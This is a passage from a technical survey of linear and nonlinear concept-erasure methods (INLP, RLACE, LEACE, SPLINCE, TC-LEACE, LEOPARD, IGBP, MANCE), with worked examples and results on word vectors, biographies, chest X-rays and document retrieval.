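| (1, 0) | −1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1.5, −1.5) |

The class means are now (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), so the concept is still linearly readable. A threshold between 0.5 and 1.5 on either coordinate classifies three of the four points correctly. The second round removes the diagonal, the only direction left, and P becomes the zero matrix. LEACE and the orthogonal projection that removes the difference of means both guard the same data and keep one dimension.

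The extra round is necessary because an orthogonal projection guards Z only if it removes the difference of means δ, which here is (0, 2). The least-squares weights point along Σ_XX⁻¹δ, which is usually a different direction. INLP therefore has to continue until the span of its removed directions contains δ. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues use the same comparison to prove that, in linear regression, INLP can remove more directions than necessary.

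Other classifiers can miss δ for different reasons. Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out that an SVM's weights depend mainly on the outermost points of each class, so its direction may not reflect where most of the data lie. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that even in a case as favourable as possible to learning the concept alone, the trained classifier still put weight on other features. Projecting out such a classifier's direction also removes part of those features.

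The example also shows a problem with using accuracy to decide when to stop. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues defined a concept as guarded when no linear classifier could beat the majority guess. After the first round, logistic regression puts its boundary at zero and classifies only two of the four points correctly, which is no better than guessing. However, its average cross-entropy loss is 0.587, compared with 0.693 for the best constant prediction, which shows that the concept is still present. A rule based only on this classifier's accuracy would stop here, even though another threshold classifies three points correctly.

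### The 2020 tests

Ravfogel and colleagues first tested INLP on GloVe word vectors. They took the 150,000 most common words and selected the 7,500 that leaned most towards "he", the 7,500 that leaned most towards "she" and 7,500 neutral ones. Before the projection, a linear SVM distinguished male-leaning from female-leaning words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%.

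Learning the directions from data removed more gender information than picking them by hand. A linear classifier was 54.4% accurate at predicting gender after ten rounds of INLP, compared with 80.7% after removing ten differences between hand-picked pairs such as "woman" and "man". INLP also removed the clusters that Gonen and Goldberg had found after the earlier hand-picked projection. When the most biased words were sorted into two clusters without labels, the score for overlap with gender fell from 100% to 0.31%.

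Professions still kept many of their old neighbours. The correlation between a profession's original bias and the share of its nearest neighbours that had been biased the same way fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. This can happen even when a linear classifier is at chance, because a word's neighbours depend on many directions together. Nonlinear classifiers can also often recover information that a linear one cannot. In *TEMPER*'s test on faces, 20 rounds of INLP lowered the accuracy of a logistic regression for gender from 65.1% to 49.5%, but a worst-case measure of leakage stayed at 95.8%.

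The second test used 393,423 short web biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. BERT turned each biography into a vector, and a linear classifier predicted the profession from it. Ravfogel and colleagues measured bias by the true-positive-rate gap, which is the difference between the share of women and the share of men in a profession whom the classifier labels correctly. They combined the gaps for all professions into a single score by taking their root mean square.

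After 300 rounds of INLP, the gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and profession accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The correlation between the gap in a profession and its share of women fell from 0.883 to 0.470. Each round trained the gender classifier on a single randomly chosen profession, because the gap measures differences within professions, and gender may be readable among nurses even when it is not readable in the dataset as a whole.

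The effect on profession accuracy depended on the text representation. With simple word counts, accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.1% while the gap fell from 0.203 to 0.124. With summed word vectors, accuracy fell from 78.1% to 73.0%.

In a controlled test on tweets, INLP reduced task accuracy more when the concept was correlated with the task. The task was to predict sentiment, and the concept was whether the tweet was in African American or Standard American English. When both dialects were equally common among happy and sad tweets, INLP lowered sentiment accuracy from 76% to 75% and the gap between dialects from 0.19 to 0.16. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English, INLP lowered accuracy from 84% to 67% and the gap from 0.45 to 0.15.

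### RLACE: choosing the directions as a game

INLP trains a classifier and then removes what it used. Relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE), which Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues introduced in 2022, searches for a projection that leaves even the best classifier with a high loss. They write this as a game,

min_θ max_P Σ_n loss(Z_n, θᵀPx_n),

in which θ holds the classifier's weights and P is an orthogonal projection that removes at most k directions. The classifier minimises the loss and the projection maximises it.

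For linear regression with centred data and k = 1, the game's exact solution is to remove the direction of the covariance between x and Z, which for two classes is the direction of the difference between the class means. Logistic regression has no such formula, and the search for P is hard because an average of two projections is usually not a projection. RLACE therefore searches a larger set that contains these averages, the symmetric matrices with eigenvalues between 0 and 1 and a fixed trace. It alternates gradient steps on θ and P and moves P back into the set after each step. In the word-vector test, the final matrix was close to a projection.

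On GloVe embeddings, removing one dimension with RLACE reduced the accuracy of linear gender classifiers to almost 50%, a level INLP had not reached after removing 20. This changes the interpretation of the 2020 INLP result, in which gender appeared to span dozens or hundreds of directions. Many perpendicular directions can each partly predict gender, but they do so through the same difference between the class means, so removing that difference is enough.

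The biographies gave a similar result. In this version of the test, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues first compressed BERT's vectors to 300 dimensions, and they retrained the profession classifier after each projection. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time:

| Eraser | Dimensions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
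| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| RLACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| RLACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% | 0.102 |

Removing one dimension with RLACE hid gender from a linear classifier about as well as removing 100 with INLP, and it lowered profession accuracy by 0.3 percentage points instead of 7.2. But the gap between men and women in the profession classifier's results did not closely follow gender accuracy. After BERT was fine-tuned on the profession task, removing one dimension lowered gender accuracy from 96.9% to 54.6% but the gap only from 0.123 to 0.117. Chance-level gender accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a profession classifier will treat men and women alike.

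Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) repeated the comparison in *Shielded Representations* and also found that RLACE reduced accuracy less than INLP, both with BERT and with RoBERTa, a similar language model. With BERT, profession accuracy fell from 79.9% to 75.7% after INLP and to 79.8% after RLACE. The gain in fairness varied widely between the two models. The gap fell from 0.156 to 0.135 with both methods in BERT, but from 0.193 to 0.107 with INLP and 0.118 with RLACE in RoBERTa.

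### One mean projection, and the effect of losing dimensions

Mean projection removes the difference between class means directly, without a game. Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared it with INLP on the 2020 tests. With two classes of GloVe words, a single projection lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to 50.6%, while INLP took 14 rounds to reach the same level. Mean projection also disturbed the other words less. When they checked the three nearest neighbours of each of 40 random words, mean projection had changed 8 of the 120 neighbours and INLP had changed 43.

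One result on SimLex-999, a list of word pairs that people have rated for similarity, seemed to favour INLP. In the 2020 test, the correlation between these ratings and the similarity of the word vectors rose from 0.373 to 0.489 after INLP, even though the projection had destroyed information. Ravfogel and colleagues suggested that many vectors had contained a large gender component unrelated to human judgements. If so, removing gender by any method should help, but mean projection raised the correlation only to 0.385.

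Haghighatkhah and colleagues noticed that most of INLP's improvement came between rounds 8 and 14, when the gender classifier was already near chance. They then replaced the later rounds with projections along random directions, choosing directions of high variance more often:

| Projections applied | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| None | 0.373 |
| Mean projection | 0.385 |
| INLP, 35 rounds | 0.489 |
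| INLP, 8 rounds, then 27 random directions | 0.486 |
| Mean projection, then 34 random directions | 0.478 |
| 35 random directions only | 0.447 |

The random rows are averages over 500 runs. Removing random directions alone accounts for most of the improvement, and removing them after mean projection reproduces nearly all of it. So the gain comes mainly from reducing the number of dimensions, regardless of what they encode. A test of stereotyped associations, such as female names with family words, gave more mixed results. Removing random directions after mean projection roughly matched INLP's lower scores in one of three comparisons. But removing random directions alone slightly increased the associations in most cases, so removing gender first mattered in this test.

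When an experiment uses INLP to test whether a concept matters, a change after 35 rounds may have nothing to do with the concept. To find out, researchers need to compare it with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. Razdan and Balamurugan made this comparison for each eraser in the test described earlier.

On the biographies, the results of mean projection and INLP were closer. Haghighatkhah and colleagues computed a separate difference of means for each of the 28 professions and removed them all. With BERT vectors, profession accuracy was 75.2% after mean projection and 74.7% after INLP, but mean projection reduced the gap by 52%, compared with 64% for INLP. INLP's many extra rounds may therefore have removed some within-profession differences that the means missed, though this experiment had no random control to rule out other causes.

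### LEACE on the biographies

*LEACE* used the same biographies to compare the three methods by the size of their edits. INLP and RLACE each removed between 1 and 100 dimensions, while LEACE removed one. LEACE was the only method that brought logistic regression to chance with a small edit. RLACE came close to this result, but LEACE was about a hundred times faster because it only evaluates a formula.

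After LEACE, profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the true-positive-rate gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392. Refitting the profession classifier on the edited vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158, which reversed most of the improvement in fairness even though LEACE had removed the difference of means.

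Linear guardedness applies to the whole dataset, but the gap depends on how scores differ between men and women in the same profession. Differences between men and women within a profession can survive the erasure, as with the chest tubes described earlier, and a refitted classifier can use them.

Refitting also affects comparisons between papers. RLACE's 25% reduction, from 0.145 to 0.109, was measured after retraining the profession classifier. LEACE's reduction was 58% before refitting and 20% after, so comparing LEACE's 0.084 with RLACE's 0.109 would give a misleading impression of which eraser is fairer.

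### Removing source and language from document embeddings

In the tests so far, the goal of erasure is to hide a concept. Erasure can also remove a feature that interferes with comparing documents. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector represents topic and the second represents language. A German text has the vector (1, 2), its French translation has (1, −2), and a German text on another topic has (−1, 2). The dot product of the first text with its translation is −3, but with the unrelated German text it is 3, so a search for similar documents returns the unrelated text. Setting the language coordinate to zero changes the dot products to 1 and −1, and the translation ranks first.

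Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, applied LEACE to this problem with ten embedding models, which turn whole documents into vectors. One test used summaries of Swiss court decisions in German, French and Italian. They removed language and counted how often a summary's nearest neighbour was the same decision in the other language, a measure called Recall@1. Another test removed the source from summaries of US Supreme Court cases. These are some of the results:

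| Documents | Model | Recall@1 before | Recall@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| German and Italian | E5-large | 0.175 | 0.826 |
| German and French | E5-base | 0.178 | 0.748 |
| French and Italian | E5-large | 0.831 | 0.983 |
| German and Italian | MiniLM | 0.003 | 0.023 |
| LexisNexis and Wikipedia | E5-small | 0.176 | 0.353 |

MiniLM remained almost useless for matching German with Italian, because it never learned a shared representation of content and erasing language information cannot create one. Erasure also helped when the documents shared only a broad policy area. In a mixture of congressional bills and newspaper articles embedded with GIST-small, the share of documents that belonged to their cluster's main policy area rose from 38.0% to 54.9%.

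The gains tended to be largest where a single direction dominated the original vectors. Across the matching tests, the share of variance along the first principal component correlated at 0.79 with the percentage improvement in Recall@1. That component separated the German and French summaries almost perfectly before the edit, but the two groups overlapped afterwards. Removing principal components instead of using LEACE gave less consistent gains and did much more harm on unrelated tasks.

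Fan and colleagues fitted each eraser on the same documents that they then searched. This suits a fixed archive but doesn't show how well the eraser would work on documents added later. To check for side effects on other data, they applied two of the erasers, one for bills and newspapers and one for court summaries, to standard legal and news benchmarks. Average performance did not fall with either model tested. These are stricter tests of damage than a retrained probe, because a search compares the edited vectors directly and has no weights to adjust.

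Their explanation of why erasure helps assumes that content and source are uncorrelated. If one source wrote mostly about immigration, removing the source would also remove some information about that topic. The method also needs labels, with enough examples of each. It did not help with English news articles from dozens of outlets. Many of these outlets had only a handful of articles, which makes it hard to estimate the class means that LEACE relies on.

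## Keeping a correlated task intact while erasing a concept

Erasing gender can remove evidence about a person's profession even if a model stores the two in separate coordinates. An eraser that guarantees linear guardedness has to remove every direction that covaries with gender. If most nurses in the data are women, those directions include part of the evidence for "nurse".

As an example, let Y be 1 for nurses and −1 for people in other jobs, let Z be 1 for women and −1 for men, and let x = (Y, Z). Half of the people are nurses, and women make up 80% of the nurses and 20% of the others. The correlation between Y and Z is then 0.6, and the covariances of x with the two labels are

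Σ_XZ = (0.6, 1) and Σ_XY = (1, 0.6).

Setting the second coordinate to zero would not erase gender, because it would leave Y unchanged, and Y predicts gender, averaging 0.6 for women and −0.6 for men. To erase gender, P has to map the vector (0.6, 1) to zero. LEACE does this by mapping x to (Y − 0.6Z, 0), which lowers the first coordinate's covariance with profession from 1 to 0.64 and the second's from 0.6 to 0.

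Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, called existing erasers "overzealous" for this reason. They estimated the concept and task subspaces together to separate them, but their method gives up linear guardedness. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, found a way to keep linear guardedness.

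### SPLINCE

Their method, SPLINCE (simultaneous projection for linear concept removal and covariance preservation), adds a second condition to the one behind LEACE:

PΣ_XZ = 0 and PΣ_XY = Σ_XY.

SPLINCE uses a matrix P whose null space contains the columns of Σ_XZ, the covariance between the vectors and the concept, and whose range contains the columns of Σ_XY, the covariance between the vectors and the task. Among the matrices that meet both conditions, it selects the one that minimises the mean squared change to the vectors. Like LEACE, it whitens the centred vectors with W, projects them, then undoes the whitening and adds the mean back. LEACE's projection is orthogonal, while SPLINCE uses an oblique projection that removes the columns of WΣ_XZ and keeps the columns of WΣ_XY, along with every direction perpendicular to both.

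Let the columns of U be an orthonormal basis of the space perpendicular to WΣ_XZ, and let the columns of V be an orthonormal basis of the space that the oblique projection keeps. The matrix is then

P = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW.

Multiplying by Uᵀ sends the concept's covariance to zero. The product V(UᵀV)⁻¹Uᵀ leaves every column of V unchanged, because V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀV = V.

SPLINCE and LEACE coincide when the covariances of x with Y and with Z are perpendicular after whitening. Being perpendicular before whitening isn't enough. For two binary labels, the cosine of the angle θ between the whitened covariances equals the correlation between the best linear predictions of Y and Z from x, so the two methods coincide when those predictions are uncorrelated.

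In the example, SPLINCE maps x to 1.5625(Y − 0.6Z) × (1, 0.6). The result has zero covariance with gender, and its covariance with profession is still (1, 0.6).

#### When it exists and what it costs

The SPLINCE projection exists when the spans of the two covariances share only the zero vector, which is also the condition for removing some feature directions exactly while keeping others. With two yes-or-no labels, this condition fails only if the covariance vectors are parallel.

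SPLINCE's edit grows as WΣ_XZ and WΣ_XY become closer to parallel. Both LEACE and SPLINCE subtract a multiple of Σ_XZ from x. The multiple is hᵀW(x − μ) for some vector h, and its mean square is ‖h‖². LEACE requires h to have a dot product of 1 with WΣ_XZ, and SPLINCE also requires a dot product of 0 with WΣ_XY. Under SPLINCE, only the part of WΣ_XZ perpendicular to WΣ_XY can therefore contribute to the first dot product. If θ is the angle between the two vectors, that part is sin θ times as long as WΣ_XZ, so h has to be 1/sin θ times as long as it is for LEACE, and the mean squared change to x is 1/sin²θ times as large.

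In the example, cos θ is 0.6 and the mean squared change rises from 1.36 to 2.125, a factor of 1.56. The factor is about 10 at a cosine of 0.95 and 50 at 0.99. Protecting a task that is nearly identical to the concept therefore distorts the vectors heavily, as does any oblique projection whose removed and kept directions almost align.

### When the choice between SPLINCE and LEACE matters

In the example, the outputs of both erasers depend on x only through Y − 0.6Z, so a newly trained classifier can make the same predictions from either. More generally, Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections have the same null space, a linear model refitted on either one's outputs makes the same predictions, provided that the loss has a unique minimum and training does not penalise large weights. The protected covariance makes a difference only if training includes such a penalty or the model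 keeps its original weights.

A penalty favours signals that a classifier can use with small weights. In the example, SPLINCE's output is 1.8 times as long as LEACE's, so the classifier can use it with correspondingly smaller weights.

Holstege and colleagues used the web biographies described earlier to test the case with a penalty. The task was to predict whether a person was a professor. They drew samples in which a chosen share of the men were professors and the same share of the women were not, and varied this share to change the strength of the correlation. For each sample, they fine-tuned BERT to recognise professors, erased gender from its final vectors and refitted a logistic regression with a penalty whose strength they chose on validation data. Profession and gender were uncorrelated in the test set, so a classifier that used gender as a shortcut would do badly.

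With the share at 90%, LEACE kept only 7% of the squared length of the task's covariance vector, and SAL kept 0.1%. SPLINCE keeps all of it by construction, and Holstege and colleagues report that it outperformed both on the biographies. But its lead over LEACE disappeared when they used a weak penalty, as the theorem predicts. There was also no difference after retraining on the task of recognising all 28 professions.

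Other researchers have also found little difference between SPLINCE and LEACE. On the chest X-rays discussed earlier, He and colleagues reported that the AUROCs of retrained linear classifiers differed by at most 0.009 between the two methods. Pont and Garth compared the methods on four datasets of stored vectors, using worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of task label and concept label. The scores were identical on three datasets and differed by half a percentage point on the fourth.

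One of the four datasets was Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Erasing the background lowered worst-group accuracy from 56.5% to 13.7% with both SPLINCE and LEACE. Pont and Garth then trained a transformation that reduces how much task information LEACE removes along with the concept. When they applied it before erasure, worst-group accuracy rose to 74.2% with SPLINCE and 74.5% with LEACE, so the transformation affected accuracy far more than the choice of eraser did.

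#### Leaving the weights fixed

Language models are the main case in which nobody refits the weights after erasure. Holstege and colleagues erased stereotypes about the gender of professions from the vectors of Llama models while trying to preserve factual gender, such as the fact that a "waitress" is a woman. In Llama 2 7B, a score for the influence of factual gender was 15.71 before erasure, 12.14 after LEACE and 24.27 after SPLINCE.

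SPLINCE kept the factual signal from weakening but moved the score further from its original value than LEACE did. Preserving a covariance in the vectors does not preserve the model's behaviour, because that also depends on how the existing weights respond to a larger edit. SPLINCE outperformed the other erasers on Winobias, a benchmark of sentences that link pronouns to occupations, but applying projections at several layers failed on that benchmark.

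### Readable among nurses alone

Neither eraser hides gender from someone who already knows a person's profession. These are the first coordinates of the edited vectors in the example:

| Group | Share of people | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, nurses | 40% | 0.4 | 0.625 |
| Men, nurses | 10% | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Women, other jobs | 10% | −1.6 | −2.5 |
| Men, other jobs | 40% | −0.4 | −0.625 |
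| All women | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| All men | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The overall means agree, so the vectors linearly guard gender. But among nurses, a threshold of 1 on the LEACE output separates women from men perfectly. He and colleagues call this conditional leakage, meaning information about the concept that the vectors reveal beyond what the task label does. They distinguish it from imputation, which is guessing the concept from the task label alone, for example by assuming that every nurse is a woman.

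Leakage of this kind is unavoidable here, as He and colleagues' earlier result about subgroups implies. To see why, let q be the share of nurses, m₁ and m₀ the average vectors of nurses and others, z₁ and z₀ the averages of Z in the two groups, and c₁ and c₀ the covariances of x with Z within them. Then

Σ_XZ = q c₁ + (1 − q)c₀ + q(1 − q)(z₁ − z₀)(m₁ − m₀).

Guarding gender makes the left side zero. If the average vectors still differ between professions, and the professions have different shares of women, the last term is not zero, so the covariances within the professions have to cancel it. In the first coordinate after LEACE, the last term is 0.384 and the covariance within each profession is −0.384.

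SPLINCE cannot avoid this problem, because protecting the task's covariance guarantees that m₁ and m₀ differ. Removing nonlinear information would not solve it either. He et al. prove that if the edited vectors are completely independent of gender but still contain information about a correlated profession, they must contain some information about gender within at least one profession.

Conditional leakage can also occur without any correlation. Suppose Y and Z are independent, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the edited vector contains only their product YZ. The product alone gives no information about Z, but anyone who knows Y can multiply the product by Y to recover Z exactly.

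To counter this kind of leakage, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each round of INLP on examples from one randomly chosen profession. But with 300 rounds in total, each profession got only about eleven rounds on average, and the method may remove hundreds of dimensions without guaranteeing anything about any one profession.

### Erasing within each task class

He and colleagues replace the rounds with a formula. It is the variant of LEACE mentioned earlier, which they call task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), and it requires

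Pc₁ = 0 and Pc₀ = 0.

P comes from applying the LEACE formula to two artificial labels, one for each class. Each label equals Z minus the average of Z in that class for examples in the class, and 0 for all other examples. The eraser removes at most two dimensions. Fitting it requires the task and concept labels, but applying it to new vectors requires no labels.

In the example, TC-LEACE maps x to (Y, 0.6Y), so male and female nurses now have the same vector. Gender is still linearly readable over the whole dataset, because the first coordinate averages 0.6 for women and −0.6 for men. This remaining covariance with gender comes entirely from the correlation between gender and profession.

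#### Chest X-rays

He and colleagues tested the method on the chest X-rays described earlier, imagining a hospital that shares image vectors so that others can detect collapsed lungs but wants to hide the tubes. The 19,237 images came from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand, and the vectors from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays. Each figure below is an AUROC on new patients, so 0.5 is chance:

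| Prediction | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, from the vectors alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

For the two tube predictions, the attacker could be a logistic regression or a small neural network.

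An attacker with only the LEACE vectors could still predict the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. A check against the diagnosis-only baseline would miss this leakage, because the attacker's overall AUROC for the tube was 0.804, while the diagnosis alone gives 0.886. LEACE left about as much of this information as TC-LEACE did, but it lowered the linear classifier's AUROC for the diagnosis by 0.176, compared with 0.042 for TC-LEACE.

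About 73% of the loss under LEACE came from comparisons between patients with and without a tube. Collapsed lungs that doctors had treated with a tube became harder to detect than untreated ones. The same thing happens in the nurse table, where the two most common groups, female nurses and men in other jobs, end up closest together. With noise added, a classifier would confuse these two groups most often.

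TC-LEACE's benefit depends on a strong correlation between the erased concept and the task. In He and colleagues' tests on photographs of faces, most of the 85 pairs of attributes were weakly correlated. LEACE's loss on comparisons between groups was only 0.011 to 0.014. TC-LEACE lowered it to 0.004–0.007, but the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss among the most strongly correlated third of the pairs, but did slightly worse than LEACE among the least correlated third.

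### Which correlation should survive

LEACE has an advantage when nobody knows what the vectors will be used for, because it needs no task label and changes the vectors as little as possible on average. Protecting one task requires a larger edit, which may damage other tasks. Holstege and colleagues argue that a small average change can still destroy information that a particular task needs. They conjecture that this information lies in the directions that covary with the task's label, but they have no theory of when protecting those directions will work better than LEACE.

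Protecting the task can also preserve the correlation that the erasure was supposed to remove. In the nurse example, the covariance that SPLINCE protects, (1, 0.6), has a component along the gender coordinate, so after the edit that coordinate still averages 0.6 for nurses and −0.6 for everyone else. If a later neuron with fixed weights reads this coordinate, its output would still reflect the stereotype that nurses are mostly female. TC-LEACE leaves the same averages, while LEACE sets the coordinate to zero.

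For the X-rays, keeping the correlation is reasonable because the recipients are entitled to the diagnosis and to whatever can be inferred from it. In hiring, however, if past discrimination shaped who became a nurse, erasing gender only within professions would preserve the effects of that discrimination. He et al. liken erasing over the whole dataset to demographic parity, which requires equal outcomes across groups, and erasing within classes to equalised odds, which requires equal outcomes across groups among people with the same true label.

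A protected task can also contain a shortcut, as in the X-ray experiment. Before any erasure, the linear classifier's score for a collapsed lung predicted the tube with an AUROC of 0.909, higher than the 0.886 from the diagnosis itself, so the classifier was probably using the tube as evidence. This AUROC fell to 0.569 after LEACE and 0.835 after TC-LEACE. But the shortcut does not explain all of TC-LEACE's advantage in diagnosis. When He and colleagues compared only patients without a tube, the linear classifier's AUROC for a collapsed lung was still 0.854 after TC-LEACE, compared with 0.808 after LEACE.

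## What nonlinear classifiers still recover

LEACE, SPLINCE and TC-LEACE all make class means equal, either over the whole dataset or within each task class. This prevents linear predictors from recovering the concept, but two classes can have the same mean and still share no points.

### A concept hidden behind equal means

Suppose x has four equally likely values, and Z is 1 when the two coordinates have the same sign and −1 when they differ. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) pattern:

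| Point | Z | x₁x₂ | Size of x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Both classes have mean (0, 0), so Σ_XZ is zero and LEACE leaves every vector unchanged. But x₁x₂ equals Z exactly, so a nonlinear classifier can still recover the concept perfectly. A neural network needs only two hidden units with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) is 2 in one class and 0 in the other.

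A projection can still erase this concept, although the covariance doesn't show which direction to remove. Projecting out the first coordinate leaves only x₂, which is 1 or −1 equally often in both classes and so carries no information about Z. Projecting out the diagonal (1, 1) instead sends both points with Z = 1 to the origin and leaves the other two unchanged, so Z can be recovered as well as before.

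Ravfogel and colleagues found nonlinear information of this kind after applying INLP to word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender had fallen to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer reached 85.0%. Iskander and colleagues repeated the test with an SVM that can draw curved boundaries, which was 94.4% accurate after INLP and 92.5% after RLACE.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that a flexible enough probe can succeed through its own power rather than because of how the vectors represent a concept. This matters less for erasure, because if a classifier beats chance on new examples, the vectors contain information about the concept, however complicated the classifier is. The model's own layers may not extract that information, though.

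### Nonlinear readers inside a transformer

A transformer's own layers can also recover Z nonlinearly. An MLP can compute the two ReLU terms above, and an attention head can compute the product x₁x₂, because its scores are dot products of two linear functions of the stream. If a token's query is x₁ and its key is x₂, its score for itself is x₁x₂ = Z. Suppose the only other visible token has a score of 0. The first token's attention weight on itself is then 0.73 when Z is 1 and 0.27 when Z is −1. If its value vector contains a constant that the other token's lacks, the head writes that constant multiplied by this weight, and a linear probe can read Z from the result. This is one way for attention to restore a concept, as it did in the astronomy model.

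*LEACE* notes that when a multiclass logistic regression passes its linear scores through a softmax, a second classifier can recover the erased concept from the resulting probabilities.

An eraser for a transformer has to account for nonlinear computations that could recover the concept from the erased vectors. Researchers can fold a fixed erasure matrix into the attention output matrix W_O, but any other eraser needs an extra computation for every vector.

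### Projections that match more than the means

After the mean, the next statistic to equalise is the covariance. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) follows LEACE with CovMatch, a projection that removes the two leading eigenvectors of the difference between the two classes' covariance matrices. In the XOR example these eigenvectors are the two diagonals, so CovMatch would remove the whole plane even though removing one coordinate is enough.

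One test of CovMatch used vectors from 13 language models and three concepts: gender, sycophancy and safety. After each edit, a small neural network was trained to predict the concept from the edited vectors. After LEACE alone, the network's accuracy was on average 18.6 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common class. Adding CovMatch reduced this margin to 8.9 points. Both steps are affine, so they can still be folded into a weight matrix and bias.

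Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, compare the entire distributions of the two classes. Their method, LEOPARD, searches for an orthogonal projection P = UUᵀ that keeps r dimensions and minimises the maximum mean discrepancy between the projected classes:

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)].

Here a and a′ are random vectors from one class, b and b′ are from the other, and k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖²/2σ²) measures how close two vectors are. The discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the XOR example, it is zero after projecting out the first coordinate but positive after projecting out a diagonal.

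LEOPARD adjusts U by gradient descent, with a penalty that keeps its columns nearly orthonormal, and then replaces UUᵀ with the nearest true projection. This procedure has difficulty removing strong linear signals, so a cascaded version first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE. On BERT vectors of the web biographies, the cascaded version with r = 150 lowered a neural network's accuracy at predicting gender from 99.4% to 55.9%, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the majority gender. But it kept only 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and profession accuracy fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. With r = 50, gender and profession accuracy were both 54.1%.

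LEOPARD did less damage on GloVe word vectors. Keeping 125 dimensions lowered gender accuracy from 100% to 51.8%, while the correlation with human ratings of word similarity fell from 0.70 to 0.64.

Restricting erasure to projections causes some of the damage. Suppose the vectors point in random directions and a concept affects only their typical length, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction for one class and 2 for the other. Any projection that keeps even one direction keeps the difference in spread, so only the zero matrix erases the concept. Dividing each vector by its length would erase the concept completely and keep the vector's direction, but this is not linear. Saillenfest and Lemberger acknowledge this limitation. On tweets, their method kept less sentiment information than two nonlinear methods and left the writer's dialect slightly easier to predict.

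### Moving each vector separately

An early approach to nonlinear erasure computed many nonlinear functions of each vector and applied a linear eraser to them. In the XOR example, we could add the product as a third coordinate, giving (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂). The linear eraser would remove the third coordinate, but multiplying the other two would recover it. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that such methods stop only classifiers that are linear in the chosen functions. In Iskander and colleagues' test on word vectors, a classifier could still predict gender with 96.2% accuracy after one of these methods was applied.

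Iskander and colleagues instead proposed iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP) in 2023. Each round trains a neural network f whose output is positive for one class and negative for the other, and then moves every vector towards the boundary where f is zero:

x → x − f(x)∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖².

The gradient ∇f(x) is the direction in which the output rises fastest. If f is linear, with f(x) = wᵀx, the gradient is w and the formula is the projection used by INLP. A ReLU network is linear within each region of the space, so the step lands exactly on the decision boundary unless it crosses into another region. The gradient differs between regions, so no single matrix can reproduce the edit, and new vectors have to pass through every network trained during erasure.

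On BERT vectors of the biographies, IGBP lowered a neural network's accuracy at predicting gender from 99.3% to 69.7%, while INLP lowered it only to 95.8%. With IGBP, accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.9% to 78.8%. This was a large improvement in 2023, but gender was still far from hidden.

#### Staying close to real vectors

A step along the gradient can take a vector far from anything the model normally produces, which may damage other information. Avitan and colleagues' method, MANCE, limits each step to directions in which nearby vectors actually vary:

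1. Train a small neural network to predict the concept, and compute its gradient at x.
2. Find the nearest neighbours of x among the unedited vectors, and the main directions in which they differ from one another.
3. Keep only the part of the gradient that lies along these directions, with more weight on those where the neighbours vary most.
4. Subtract a multiple of the component of x along the result. The multiple can be far greater than one, but x may move by no more than a fixed fraction of its average distance to the neighbours.

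The method repeats these steps and retrains the network every eight rounds. A version called MANCE++ applies LEACE and CovMatch first. The starting projections are linear, but the later steps depend on each vector's neighbours, so they cannot be folded into a matrix.

Each of the 13 models and three concepts had a control task, such as predicting profession when erasing gender. These results allow control accuracy to fall by at most 5 points:

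| Method | Average leakage above majority guess (points) | Settings at chance, out of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 5 |
| INLP | 13.7 | 8 |
| IGBP | 9.4 | 4 |
| LEACE and CovMatch | 8.9 | 16 |
| Obliviator | 4.0 | 13 |
| MANCE++ without the neighbour restriction | 10.0 | 11 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 34 |

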